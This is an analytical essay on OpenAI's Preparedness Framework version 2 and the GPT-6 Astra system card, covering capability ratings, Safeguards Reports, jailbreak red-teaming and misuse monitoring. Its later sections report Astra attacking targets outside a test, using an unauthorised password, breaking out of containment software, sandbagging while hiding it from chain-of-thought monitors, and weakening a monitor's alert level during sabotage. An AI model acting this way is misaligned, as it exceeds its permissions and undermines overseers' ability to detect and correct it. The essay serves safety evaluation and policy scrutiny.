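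OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol High in biology, as before. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because he worries about sandbagging. He notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level tests.

### Was Astra below High in self-improvement?

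The High threshold for self-improvement is help worth a very good mid-career research engineer for every OpenAI researcher, relative to 2024. OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra did not reach it, after running five tests:

- finding the cause of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
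- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single processor
- improving an existing small model within five hours, again on one processor
- solving 72 machine-learning problems of the kind set in public competitions

The debugging test is the most relevant to the threshold, and Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but doesn't state the threshold in the text. It mentions no indicative threshold in the text for the other four tests. It says Astra "performs strongly" on the hardware task and beats GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up training.

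Without the threshold, it's hard to tell what 78% means. The set includes only bugs that OpenAI's researchers had solved, so the comparison is with a perfect score. But a single mid-career engineer working on 41 experiments that other people had built would surely not fix them all. If such an engineer would fix, perhaps, 60%, Astra is already better at this part of the job. OpenAI could find out by giving the same bugs to a few engineers who had not seen them, as it did with scientists and the biology questions.

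OpenAI's best argument for the verdict is that these tasks are narrower than the job. It says the small training task doesn't show that a model can design and run training at the frontier. It had made a similar point about o3's near-perfect scores on interview questions, saying that those tasks take about an hour while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. A good assistant also has to decide what to try next, notice when a result looks wrong, and keep a project going for weeks, and none of the five tests covers much of that.

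That argument explains why a high score wouldn't prove that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it doesn't show that Astra was below it. A model that fails at short, well-defined tasks very likely can't do longer and vaguer ones, and the 2025 verdict on o3 could rely on that. Astra mostly succeeds at the short tasks, so its scores are now only weak evidence that it can't do the longer ones. The September verdict therefore depends either on an indicative threshold above 78% for debugging or on judgments about the rest of the job that OpenAI did not publish.

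OpenAI could check more directly by giving the model to some of its research teams before others and comparing how quickly they finish similar experiments. The estimate would be rough, because research output is hard to measure and by 2026 nobody at OpenAI was working as they had in 2024. It would still measure what the threshold describes, which the five tests in the card measure only indirectly.

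OpenAI had no obvious reason to bias its verdict on self-improvement. The only specific requirement for a High rating in that category is strong security controls, which Astra already needed because of its biology and cybersecurity ratings. But OpenAI didn't apply the caution it had shown in biology, where it treated Astra as High because it couldn't rule that level out. For self-improvement, it stated only that Astra "does not reach" High.

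On 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. It described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first such model that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. Mowshowitz had expected the rating and gave OpenAI credit for admitting it. GPT-6 Astra may still have been below High, as OpenAI concluded in September, but the new rating suggests that it was close to the threshold, where the choice of indicative score matters most.

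### Is Astra Critical in cybersecurity?

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help or carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI's automated tests couldn't settle this. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for the High level because models were scoring too well on them, and the card's text gives no score that would count as Critical on the new ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects this score is inflated because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also found and used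 two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence comes from trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, but were not allowed to share ideas or steer the work. Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also successfully attacked a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

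Read literally, the first condition requires "many" targets, so these trials don't meet it with only two. OpenAI doesn't explain how it generalized from two to many, but the inference still seems reasonable. Major browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in general use, so a model that can break into both within two days can probably break into a lot of other software.

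Irregular's results are more mixed. Its largest set of challenges involves finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also solved nine out of ten longer attack scenarios at least once. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier.

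Both conditions for Critical mention hardened systems or targets, so Irregular's result looks like a serious objection to the rating. The SAG could have used that result, and the fact that OpenAI's own trials covered only two targets, to defend a High rating. OpenAI published Irregular's result but did not say how it weighed it against its own results.

A good reason to give OpenAI's trials more weight is that a successful attack shows the model can do it, while a failed one shows only that these testers, with this setup, didn't get it to. Irregular also tested without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. OpenAI had to delay parts of Astra's development and release because of the rating while it strengthened the safeguards, so the company probably wasn't looking for an excuse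 to call the model Critical.

The same reasoning should make us less confident in OpenAI's inference that Astra was below Critical in biology because it failed four prediction tests. If the failures in Irregular's testing don't show that Astra can't attack hardened systems, these four failures are weak evidence that it can't help an expert design a pathogen.

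## What must a Safeguards Report show, and what counts as enough?

In the Safeguards Report, OpenAI argues that the protections around a High model "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Version 2 describes what the report must contain and what kinds of evidence it could include, but doesn't specify how good the results have to be.

### From a list of dangers to a report

For each plausible way a release could lead to severe harm, OpenAI picks safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and an "efficacy threshold", the result each safeguard must reach.

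Suppose OpenAI wants to sell access to a model rated High in biology. A customer might use a jailbreak to get help growing a pathogen. OpenAI might train the model to refuse such requests, then hire 20 biologists to spend a week each trying to break the refusals. The efficacy threshold might be that at most one of them gets a usable protocol. Someone might also steal the model, so OpenAI would need security controls to prevent theft.

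In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI must describe each danger, the safeguards and security controls against it, how well they work, the risk that remains, and any notable limits of the evidence.

The SAG weighs this report alongside other evidence. It considers the model's capability level, taken from the Capabilities Report, and the risks linked to that capability in the threat model, consulting experts where needed. It considers the safeguards and how effective they are. It also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold, including any public evidence of how those companies safeguard their models.

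OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards or tests, because it can reuse those from earlier releases. This saves work, but an error in one report can carry over to every later model that relies on it.

### The claims a report can rest on

OpenAI separates the harm a malicious user could do with the model from the harm a misaligned model could do by itself. It lists three claims it could make about malicious users and five about a misaligned model, with possible tests for each:

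| Threat | Claim | What OpenAI would have to establish | One possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, even with jailbreaks | Experts try to break the refusals, and OpenAI records their success for the resources they used |
| Malicious user | Usage monitoring | If the model does help, monitors stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Testers try to open a certain number of accounts without detection |
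| Malicious user | Trust-based access | The people who get access won't use it to cause severe harm | OpenAI widens access in stages and watches for abuse |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Misaligned model | Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations without instructions | Testers build situations that might draw out harmful or deceptive behaviour |
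| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment | The model follows its instructions, and these rule out the routes to severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic trials, watching for signs such as an attempt to escape a container |
| Misaligned model | System oversight | AI and human supervisors detect and prevent harmful actions | Testers train a deliberately hostile agent and measure how much of its behaviour the monitors catch |
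| Misaligned model | System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | The model tries to break out of a weaker version of the real controls |

OpenAI calls these examples illustrative, so it can use others. They are meant for models at High, and version 2 has no equivalent for Critical.

The account-opening test shows why OpenAI has to measure success against an attacker's resources. If a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, someone who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming each try is independent (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). If OpenAI bans an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14%. But someone who can open 17 accounts gets about 50 tries again, which brings the chance back above 90%. A real attacker would probably need many answers, which makes the task harder, but readers can still learn little about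 the risk from a blocking rate alone.

The test with a hostile agent checks whether the monitors would catch a misaligned model, so OpenAI can use it without knowing whether its own model is hostile. The tests for value alignment are weaker because they rely on how the model behaves during testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that such tests can't produce strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because it might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appear during testing. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test with 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but ten million tasks after release would produce about ten such actions.

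AI Lab Watch is more hopeful about oversight and system architecture, though it expects OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws. Thezvi accepts monitoring and containment as an extra layer of defence, but thinks it would be "madness" to depend mainly on them. He doesn't see why OpenAI would consider releasing a model that is actively trying to undermine its safeguards.

The claim about lack of autonomous capability brings an inability argument into the Safeguards Report, with the same weaknesses as a "not crossed" verdict.

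For security, OpenAI requires a list of practices, such as multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits, rather than offering a choice of claims. AI Lab Watch says it can't judge the level of security from principles like these. It would like OpenAI to say which attackers it expects to withstand, and to publish statements such as "competent testers tried this attack and failed".

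### The sufficiency argument

OpenAI writes that it can meet the standard by establishing that "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm are "sufficiently addressed" by one or more of the claims. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. OpenAI has listed all the plausible known routes from this release to severe harm.
2. At least one claim covers each route.
3. Tests support each of those claims.
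4. Therefore, the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm.

Unlike the argument for a "not crossed" verdict, this one isn't valid as it stands. The premises could all be true while the unlisted routes were the dangerous ones, or while the tests supported the claims only weakly. A little notation shows what is missing. Let h₁ be the expected harm from the first route if there were no safeguards, and e₁ the share of that harm that the safeguards stop, and so on for n routes. Let u be the expected harm from routes that nobody listed. The residual risk R is then:

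R = h₁(1 − e₁) + h₂(1 − e₂) + … + hₙ(1 − eₙ) + u

The safeguards are sufficient if R is no greater than some limit, L. OpenAI's tests are about the e terms, and the report must include an assessment of R. But OpenAI gives no value for L, and it describes the argument as covering only known routes, which leaves out u.

Thezvi objects mainly to that omission. He thinks a list of dangers can work when people can anticipate everything a model does, but not when the model is smarter than the people writing the list. He also points out that OpenAI's division of risks into malicious users and misaligned models leaves out mistakes and interactions between several AI systems, both of which Google's approach includes.

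Any safety argument has to start from a list of hazards, so OpenAI can't avoid this problem entirely. It promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. But OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, so the first evidence of an unlisted route might be the catastrophe itself. Monitoring for near misses would help more, and so would making some allowance for u when assessing residual risk.

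OpenAI chooses the efficacy thresholds case by case, which is reasonable because a filter that protects a model from millions of anonymous users has to be better than one that protects it from 50 vetted laboratories. But without a value for L, OpenAI has nothing to derive the thresholds from. If it decides that a monitor must catch 90% of attacks, an outsider can't tell why 90% is enough and 80% isn't.

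OpenAI also commits to less here than it does for capability tests, where it sets indicative thresholds in advance. It doesn't explicitly promise to set efficacy thresholds before testing safeguards, though it chooses them while selecting the safeguards, which suggests that it does. The report doesn't have to include these thresholds either, so the SAG could read that a monitor caught 88% of attacks without learning that the target was 95%.

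### When protections fail together

Version 2 requires only one claim to cover each route, but OpenAI says it uses several layers in practice. It described the Safeguards Reports as consistent with its "principle of defense in depth" when it announced them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring as layers of protection. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first.

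Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor, tested separately, catches 90%. If their failures are independent, 1% of the requests get past both. But the monitor may be a language model with similar training, so a request written in an obscure code might defeat both safeguards. If both fail on the same requests, 10% get through.

OpenAI's definition of usage monitoring comes close to addressing the risk that safeguards fail together, because its claim is about cases where the model "does not refuse". The natural test would be to run the monitor on requests that got past the refusals. If it caught only 40% of them, OpenAI would know that the layers were failing together. But OpenAI's listed tests include red-teaming of "each oversight and review mechanism" and don't require testing the mechanisms in combination.

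Some layers are less likely to share a weakness. A jailbreak doesn't help anyone pass an identity check, although a stolen account could get an attacker past that check and make the monitor less likely to flag them. The risk of shared failures grows as AI does more of the safeguarding. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it relied on monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce each other, and that it expected models to do most of its security work soon. That should help the safeguards keep up with more capable models, but a flaw shared by the models doing this work could weaken all three safeguards at once.

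Part of this problem falls under "Undermining Safeguards", one of Version 2's Research Categories, which covers a model colluding with the models that oversee it or planting weaknesses in safeguard code. If OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model can or tends to do this, the potential response is to require a safeguards case that holds up anyway. The category wouldn't cover blind spots that models share without any of them trying to undermine safeguards.

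### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI explains "sufficiently minimize" by saying that safeguards must "sufficiently address" each route, which leaves "sufficiently" undefined. The closest OpenAI comes to a decision rule is saying that the SAG can recommend release when it is "confident" that the safeguards meet the standard, so in effect the SAG's confidence determines whether they are sufficient.

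AI Lab Watch approves of OpenAI's general approach to misuse, and thinks claims such as robustness are valid ways to show that a model is safe. Its main criticism is that OpenAI never states how sure it has to be that a claim is true. AI Lab Watch points out that "sufficiently minimize" would be the right standard for any dangerous model, so it doesn't distinguish a strict policy from a lax one. Since the claims are alternatives, OpenAI could also choose the ones that are easiest to support.

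When it published version 2, OpenAI said it was introducing "stronger requirements for what it means" to sufficiently minimize risk. This is true of the evidence, because OpenAI now has to consider each safeguard separately, but not of the level of risk, because OpenAI set no requirement for it that can be compared with the old one.

Safety engineers in industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as organized arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for use in a particular setting. A Safeguards Report has much of the same structure, since it links dangers to safeguards and safeguards to evidence for a particular release, but it has no published definition of "acceptably" safe.

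OpenAI has a reasonable reply, though readers have to piece it together from later documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers can draw on many years of failures in similar parts, but nobody has comparable data on terrorists using a newly released model. A stated limit of, say, one chance in 100,000 a year would therefore look more precise than the evidence allows.

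OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also added some of what was missing. In it, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. The framework applies to much smaller disasters than version 2 does, starting at about 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. For example, OpenAI might write that its case depends on no public jailbreak working for more than a day. If one then worked for a week, anyone who had read the justification would know that it no longer held.

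This partly answers the criticism, but the standard is still circular. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI won't deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", and it doesn't define either phrase. If the company does estimate probabilities, it must have some idea of which ones are too high.

The lack of data is a good reason not to publish a precise probability of catastrophe, but OpenAI could still state the standard in terms of attackers, as it does in many of its own tests. For instance, it could say that a High model's safeguards must hold against a team of five biology graduates with $100,000 and six months. Experts could argue about whether that was the right team, and testers could check whether the safeguards held.

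### When a rival releases a less protected model

OpenAI can also lower its requirements. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that category under three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
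- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that OpenAI's release adds to what already exists. If ChatGPT refuses an attacker who can get the same help from a rival model without safeguards, the refusal prevents little harm. Such refusals still hinder legitimate scientists who ask similar questions.

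The clause was controversial from the start. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who thought the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told them the race was already speeding up.

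OpenAI included the third condition specifically to avoid such a race, and it would partly work. If each company's protections were scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 60, OpenAI could drop to 61. The rival couldn't then use an identical clause to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the more protective of the two. The least careful developer's protections would therefore limit how far everyone else could lower theirs, but the clause wouldn't create a spiral by itself.

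Even this limited protection requires the companies to agree on what "more protective" means. If one has strict identity checks and weak refusals, and the other has the reverse, each could claim to be safer and lower its standards. Thezvi saw this problem and suggested that OpenAI's protections should clearly include everything the rival does, that its model should be no more capable than the rival's, and that a trusted third party should check both. He also worries that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when the rival's model is well behind. Attackers couldn't then get equivalent help elsewhere, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add real risk.

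Both blogs nevertheless approve of parts of the clause. Thezvi likes the duty to acknowledge a change publicly, and would also require OpenAI to name the other company and explain what that company did. AI Lab Watch doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but thinks a promise to share evidence is better than none. It adds that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards are ever inadequate.

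Rival companies' models can't lower a model's biology rating, but they can still influence how much protection the rating requires. The SAG already weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models for every Safeguards Report. If it knew of an unprotected rival model, it could conclude that moderate safeguards were "sufficient" without formally lowering any requirement, and OpenAI might then see no need for a public acknowledgement. Version 2 doesn't clearly rule this out.

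OpenAI has since asked for outside help with the competitive pressure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for collective action by the leading developers and for government measures that "shift incentives", so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. If governments required the same minimum safeguards of every developer, OpenAI would have much less reason to use the clause.

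### How the two reports combine

A wrong "not crossed" verdict is especially costly, because OpenAI doesn't then have to write a Safeguards Report at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is over the threshold and would cause 1,000 expected deaths if OpenAI released it without safeguards. Let m be the chance that the SAG misses the dangerous capability, and e the share of harm that the safeguards prevent if the SAG catches it. The expected number of deaths is then 1,000 × [m + (1 − m)(1 − e)].

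| Chance of missing the capability (m) | Share of harm stopped (e) | Expected deaths from a missed capability | Expected deaths despite safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 97.5 |
| 5% | 99% | 50 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| 1% | 95% | 10 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| 1% | 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

In the first row, the 5% chance of missing the capability leaves about as much expected harm as the 5% of harm that the safeguards fail to stop. Better safeguards can't bring the total below 50, because OpenAI doesn't apply them when it misses the capability. Reducing the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% saves exactly as many lives as improving the safeguards from 95% to 99%.

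The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a model that the SAG wrongly clears will usually have some protections. It may inherit them from an earlier model rated High, or have them because OpenAI treats every new model as potentially High in cybersecurity. If these protections stop 80% of the harm, the 50 deaths in the first row fall to 10.

Inherited protections help less when a model passes from High to Critical. Safeguards for a High model in biology have to stop novices from making known threats. If the SAG wrongly finds that the model is below Critical, those same safeguards will have to stop experts trying to develop new threats, who may have good credentials and plausible reasons for asking. It is therefore more worrying that the evidence that GPT-6 Astra was below Critical in biology was weak.

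The example also treats the two kinds of error as separate, but they can have a common cause. OpenAI uses the same threat model to choose its capability tests and to list the routes its safeguards must cover. If the threat model leaves out a route, the tests may miss the capability that route requires. The safeguards may also miss attacks by that route, even if the SAG rates the model High for some other reason.

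OpenAI has to assess residual risk only after a "crossed" verdict. In the first row of the table, the 47.5 deaths would appear in a Safeguards Report as residual risk, but the other 50 would not appear in any required document. OpenAI could correct this by adding to the Capabilities Report an estimate of the chance that a "not crossed" verdict is wrong.

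## Does the published evidence show that the safeguards are enough?

OpenAI's published tests are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is harder to misuse than earlier models. They don't show how much risk of severe harm remains, and OpenAI doesn't say which scores would have been too low for release.

### The first tests, in 2025

OpenAI first applied its High-level biology safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High because a series of small improvements had brought its models close to the threshold.

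OpenAI reported that refusal training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another, and gave a figure of 84% for its monitor on a third. Sixteen outside researchers with relevant PhDs attacked the system 110 times, and 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks, which work on many different prohibited requests. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that OpenAI patched all seven before release.

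AISI had much better access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI let AISI's testers read the safety monitors' reasoning and switch off some protections to probe the others. AISI's success therefore doesn't show that a terrorist could have found the seven attacks. Further attacks might still be easy to find, even after the patches. On launch day, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make the agent answer ten prohibited questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in biology when it released that model in August.

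### The argument for Astra

Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Pieced together from the system card, the argument is roughly this:

1. OpenAI has identified the main ways Astra could contribute to severe harm.
2. Astra refuses dangerous requests, even when users try to jailbreak it.
3. Monitors block most of the dangerous help that Astra would otherwise give, and OpenAI bans persistent offenders.
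4. Only people OpenAI has vetted can use the most dangerous capabilities.
5. Astra rarely takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, and monitors contain the ones it does take.
6. Security controls stop anyone from stealing the model, and stop the model from breaking out.
7. Therefore, the remaining risk is low enough for release.

### Which threats OpenAI considered

For cyberattacks, OpenAI names three catastrophic scenarios. In one, an attacker develops an exploit for widely used software that spreads from machine to machine. In another, the attacker disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure. In the third, the attacker breaks into international financial systems and causes billions of dollars in losses, which could be far less than the hundreds of billions in version 2's definition of severe harm. OpenAI considers both well-funded attackers and smaller groups, including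 people who split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several accounts. It doesn't report how likely it thinks any of the scenarios are.

OpenAI has three scenarios for biology too, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It has shown them only to selected outside experts because the details could help an attacker. Keeping them secret seems right, but it means the public can't check whether OpenAI has left out any important scenarios.

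The biology case also depends on OpenAI's hypothesis that attackers would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, which is why it worries less about a single dangerous answer. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers and keeps rephrasing blocked requests, the safeguards block 80% of requests, and each try has an independent chance of success. The attacker would get all 20 answers after about 100 requests, but by then OpenAI would have blocked about 80 requests from the same person. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how quickly OpenAI notices and bans the account, and whether the attacker can open another.

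This reasoning is less reassuring for cyberattacks. A novice still has to carry out biological advice in a laboratory, while anyone can copy and run a finished exploit. In OpenAI's trial, however, Astra needed 41 hours in total to attack the current version of a browser, which would give a monitor plenty of time to notice.

### How well Astra resists jailbreaks

OpenAI published these results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

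| Test | What the testers attacked | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses cybersecurity jailbreaks | The model alone | 91.5% | 59.0% |
| Refuses high-risk biology jailbreaks | The model alone | 97.3% | 5.8% |
| Refuses severe biology jailbreaks | The model alone | 98.2% | 10.3% |
| Refuses biology requests that SecureBio thinks it should refuse | The model with safeguards | 82.9% | 66.2% |
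| Answers harmless biology requests from SecureBio | The model with safeguards | 95.3% | 99% |

OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts for the first three tests. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's high scores aren't just due to training on similar prompts. But the attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, which biases the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's favor.

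Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts, but a real attacker can keep trying. An unsafe answer might also be only one small step in an attack, and OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers it uses in production. The refusal rate therefore can't be converted into a probability of severe harm.

Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to a real attack. The attacker talks with the model and changes tactics based on its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those it trained on.

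SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards and reported a figure of 82.9%, meaning that about one in six requests that should have failed by SecureBio's standard got an answer. SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in how dangerous they are. Astra scored higher on OpenAI's own refusal test, which leaves out the monitors. It responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, where the information has both harmless and harmful uses. Adding safeguards shouldn't make a system refuse less, so the gap probably comes from the choice of requests and from different views about what Astra should refuse.

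It's hard to find a pass mark in the published evidence. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same card and rated both High in biology, as it had Astra. GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks and Luna refused 73.8%, compared with 97.3% for Astra. OpenAI found the safeguards sufficient for all three. Either the pass mark for this test is below 74%, or OpenAI was counting on other safeguards to make up the difference.

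### What the red teams found

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, testing the model and its safeguards together. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a thousand GPUs for about eight days. That estimate includes the computing used to run Astra but not the models attacking it. The attackers could often see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which real attackers can't.

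Known cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. A search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI doesn't say how many it found or how much computing each one took. In version 2, it suggested measuring red-teamers' success relative to their resources, but here it reports only the resources. If it had reported finding one new jailbreak per 10,000 GPU-hours, for example, readers could at least estimate what an attack might cost. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like this, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

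Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak weakened the model. The testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user could.

This is better than the result for ChatGPT agent, where AISI alone found seven universal attacks, but the tests aren't equivalent. OpenAI doesn't name the four companies or say how long they spent, and a week of failed attempts would be much weaker evidence than six months of them. AISI tested Astra's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor, but OpenAI reports no attempt by AISI to break the model's protections against misuse.

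### Monitoring for misuse

Astra's monitoring starts with a quick classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a "safety reasoner", a model that decides whether a response is dangerous enough to block. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns in Astra's internal activity and pauses the answer while another system checks it. Accounts that trigger enough warnings get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one, and may be banned.

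OpenAI tested these monitors on borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and invented examples. It says the safety reasoner performs about as well as the one used for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 was below Critical in cybersecurity. If a monitor misses the same share of dangerous requests on a more capable model, the expected harm is greater, so Astra's other layers of safeguards have to improve enough to compensate.

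The card gives some block rates in an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI launched in late September. OpenAI tested whether its safeguards worked as well for dots as for Codex, its coding tool. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. The test shows that the two products have similar protection, but OpenAI doesn't say why 85% is good enough, or whether Astra itself refused any of the other 15%.

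OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to keep the layers of safeguards from failing together. But it doesn't describe testing the monitors on only the requests that got past those refusals.

### Trusted access and security

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted cybersecurity defenders access to more of Astra's abilities. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack is possible. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For red-teaming tasks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

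These tests mainly measure whether defenders can do their jobs. The 2.4% also suggests that the default protections work well against people who openly ask for an exploit. But the jump to 92% shows that protection depends heavily on the vetting, because an attacker who took over a Daybreak Blue account would face little resistance to developing exploits. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more general cyber requests, however.

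OpenAI includes hijacked accounts in its threat model and requires stronger account security from individual members. It started with a small number of organizations, which should limit the damage from mistakes. But it reports no test in which someone tried to join under a false identity or take over a member's account, so almost no published measurements support the claim that trusted users will stay trustworthy.

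For most of its security controls, OpenAI also gives no results from people who tried to defeat them. It describes sensible measures: encryption, restricted access, isolated networks and programmes to detect insiders who might steal the model.

One of Astra's capability tests comes closest to measuring the safeguards. OpenAI gave the model 22 pieces of software of the kinds it uses to contain AI systems, and Astra broke through 10 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software because further barriers surround it, such as hardened virtual machines. That may well be true, but the published result doesn't cover those outer barriers, which the case for containment depends on because the inner ones often failed.

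### Harmful actions by Astra itself

OpenAI regards Astra's alignment as the main protection against harmful actions that nobody asked for, and monitoring as a second layer. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 55.4% of the time.

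AISI got a different result from a similar test. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected its behaviour. Even so, a score of zero on one test doesn't mean that Astra always stays within limits, as OpenAI acknowledged in an update to the card.

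OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with Astra doing the work. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases (about 630 per million tasks), such as Astra using a password it had no permission to use, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged no cases at the highest level, where the model is carrying out a broader harmful plan. Given the sample size, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about 55 per million, at 95% confidence, assuming the monitor would have detected every one.

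That assumption is weaker for Astra than for earlier models. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra is much better at controlling what it writes there. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long (words or parts of words), Astra could follow instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

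Monitors do much better when they can also see what the model does, as OpenAI's production monitor can. A monitor with full access caught every attack on the planted target, even when OpenAI had told Astra to hide the attack. In a test of sabotage against simulated OpenAI systems, Astra almost never got past a specialized monitor with the same access. But it sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitoring system from rating the sabotage top priority, the level that pages the security team.

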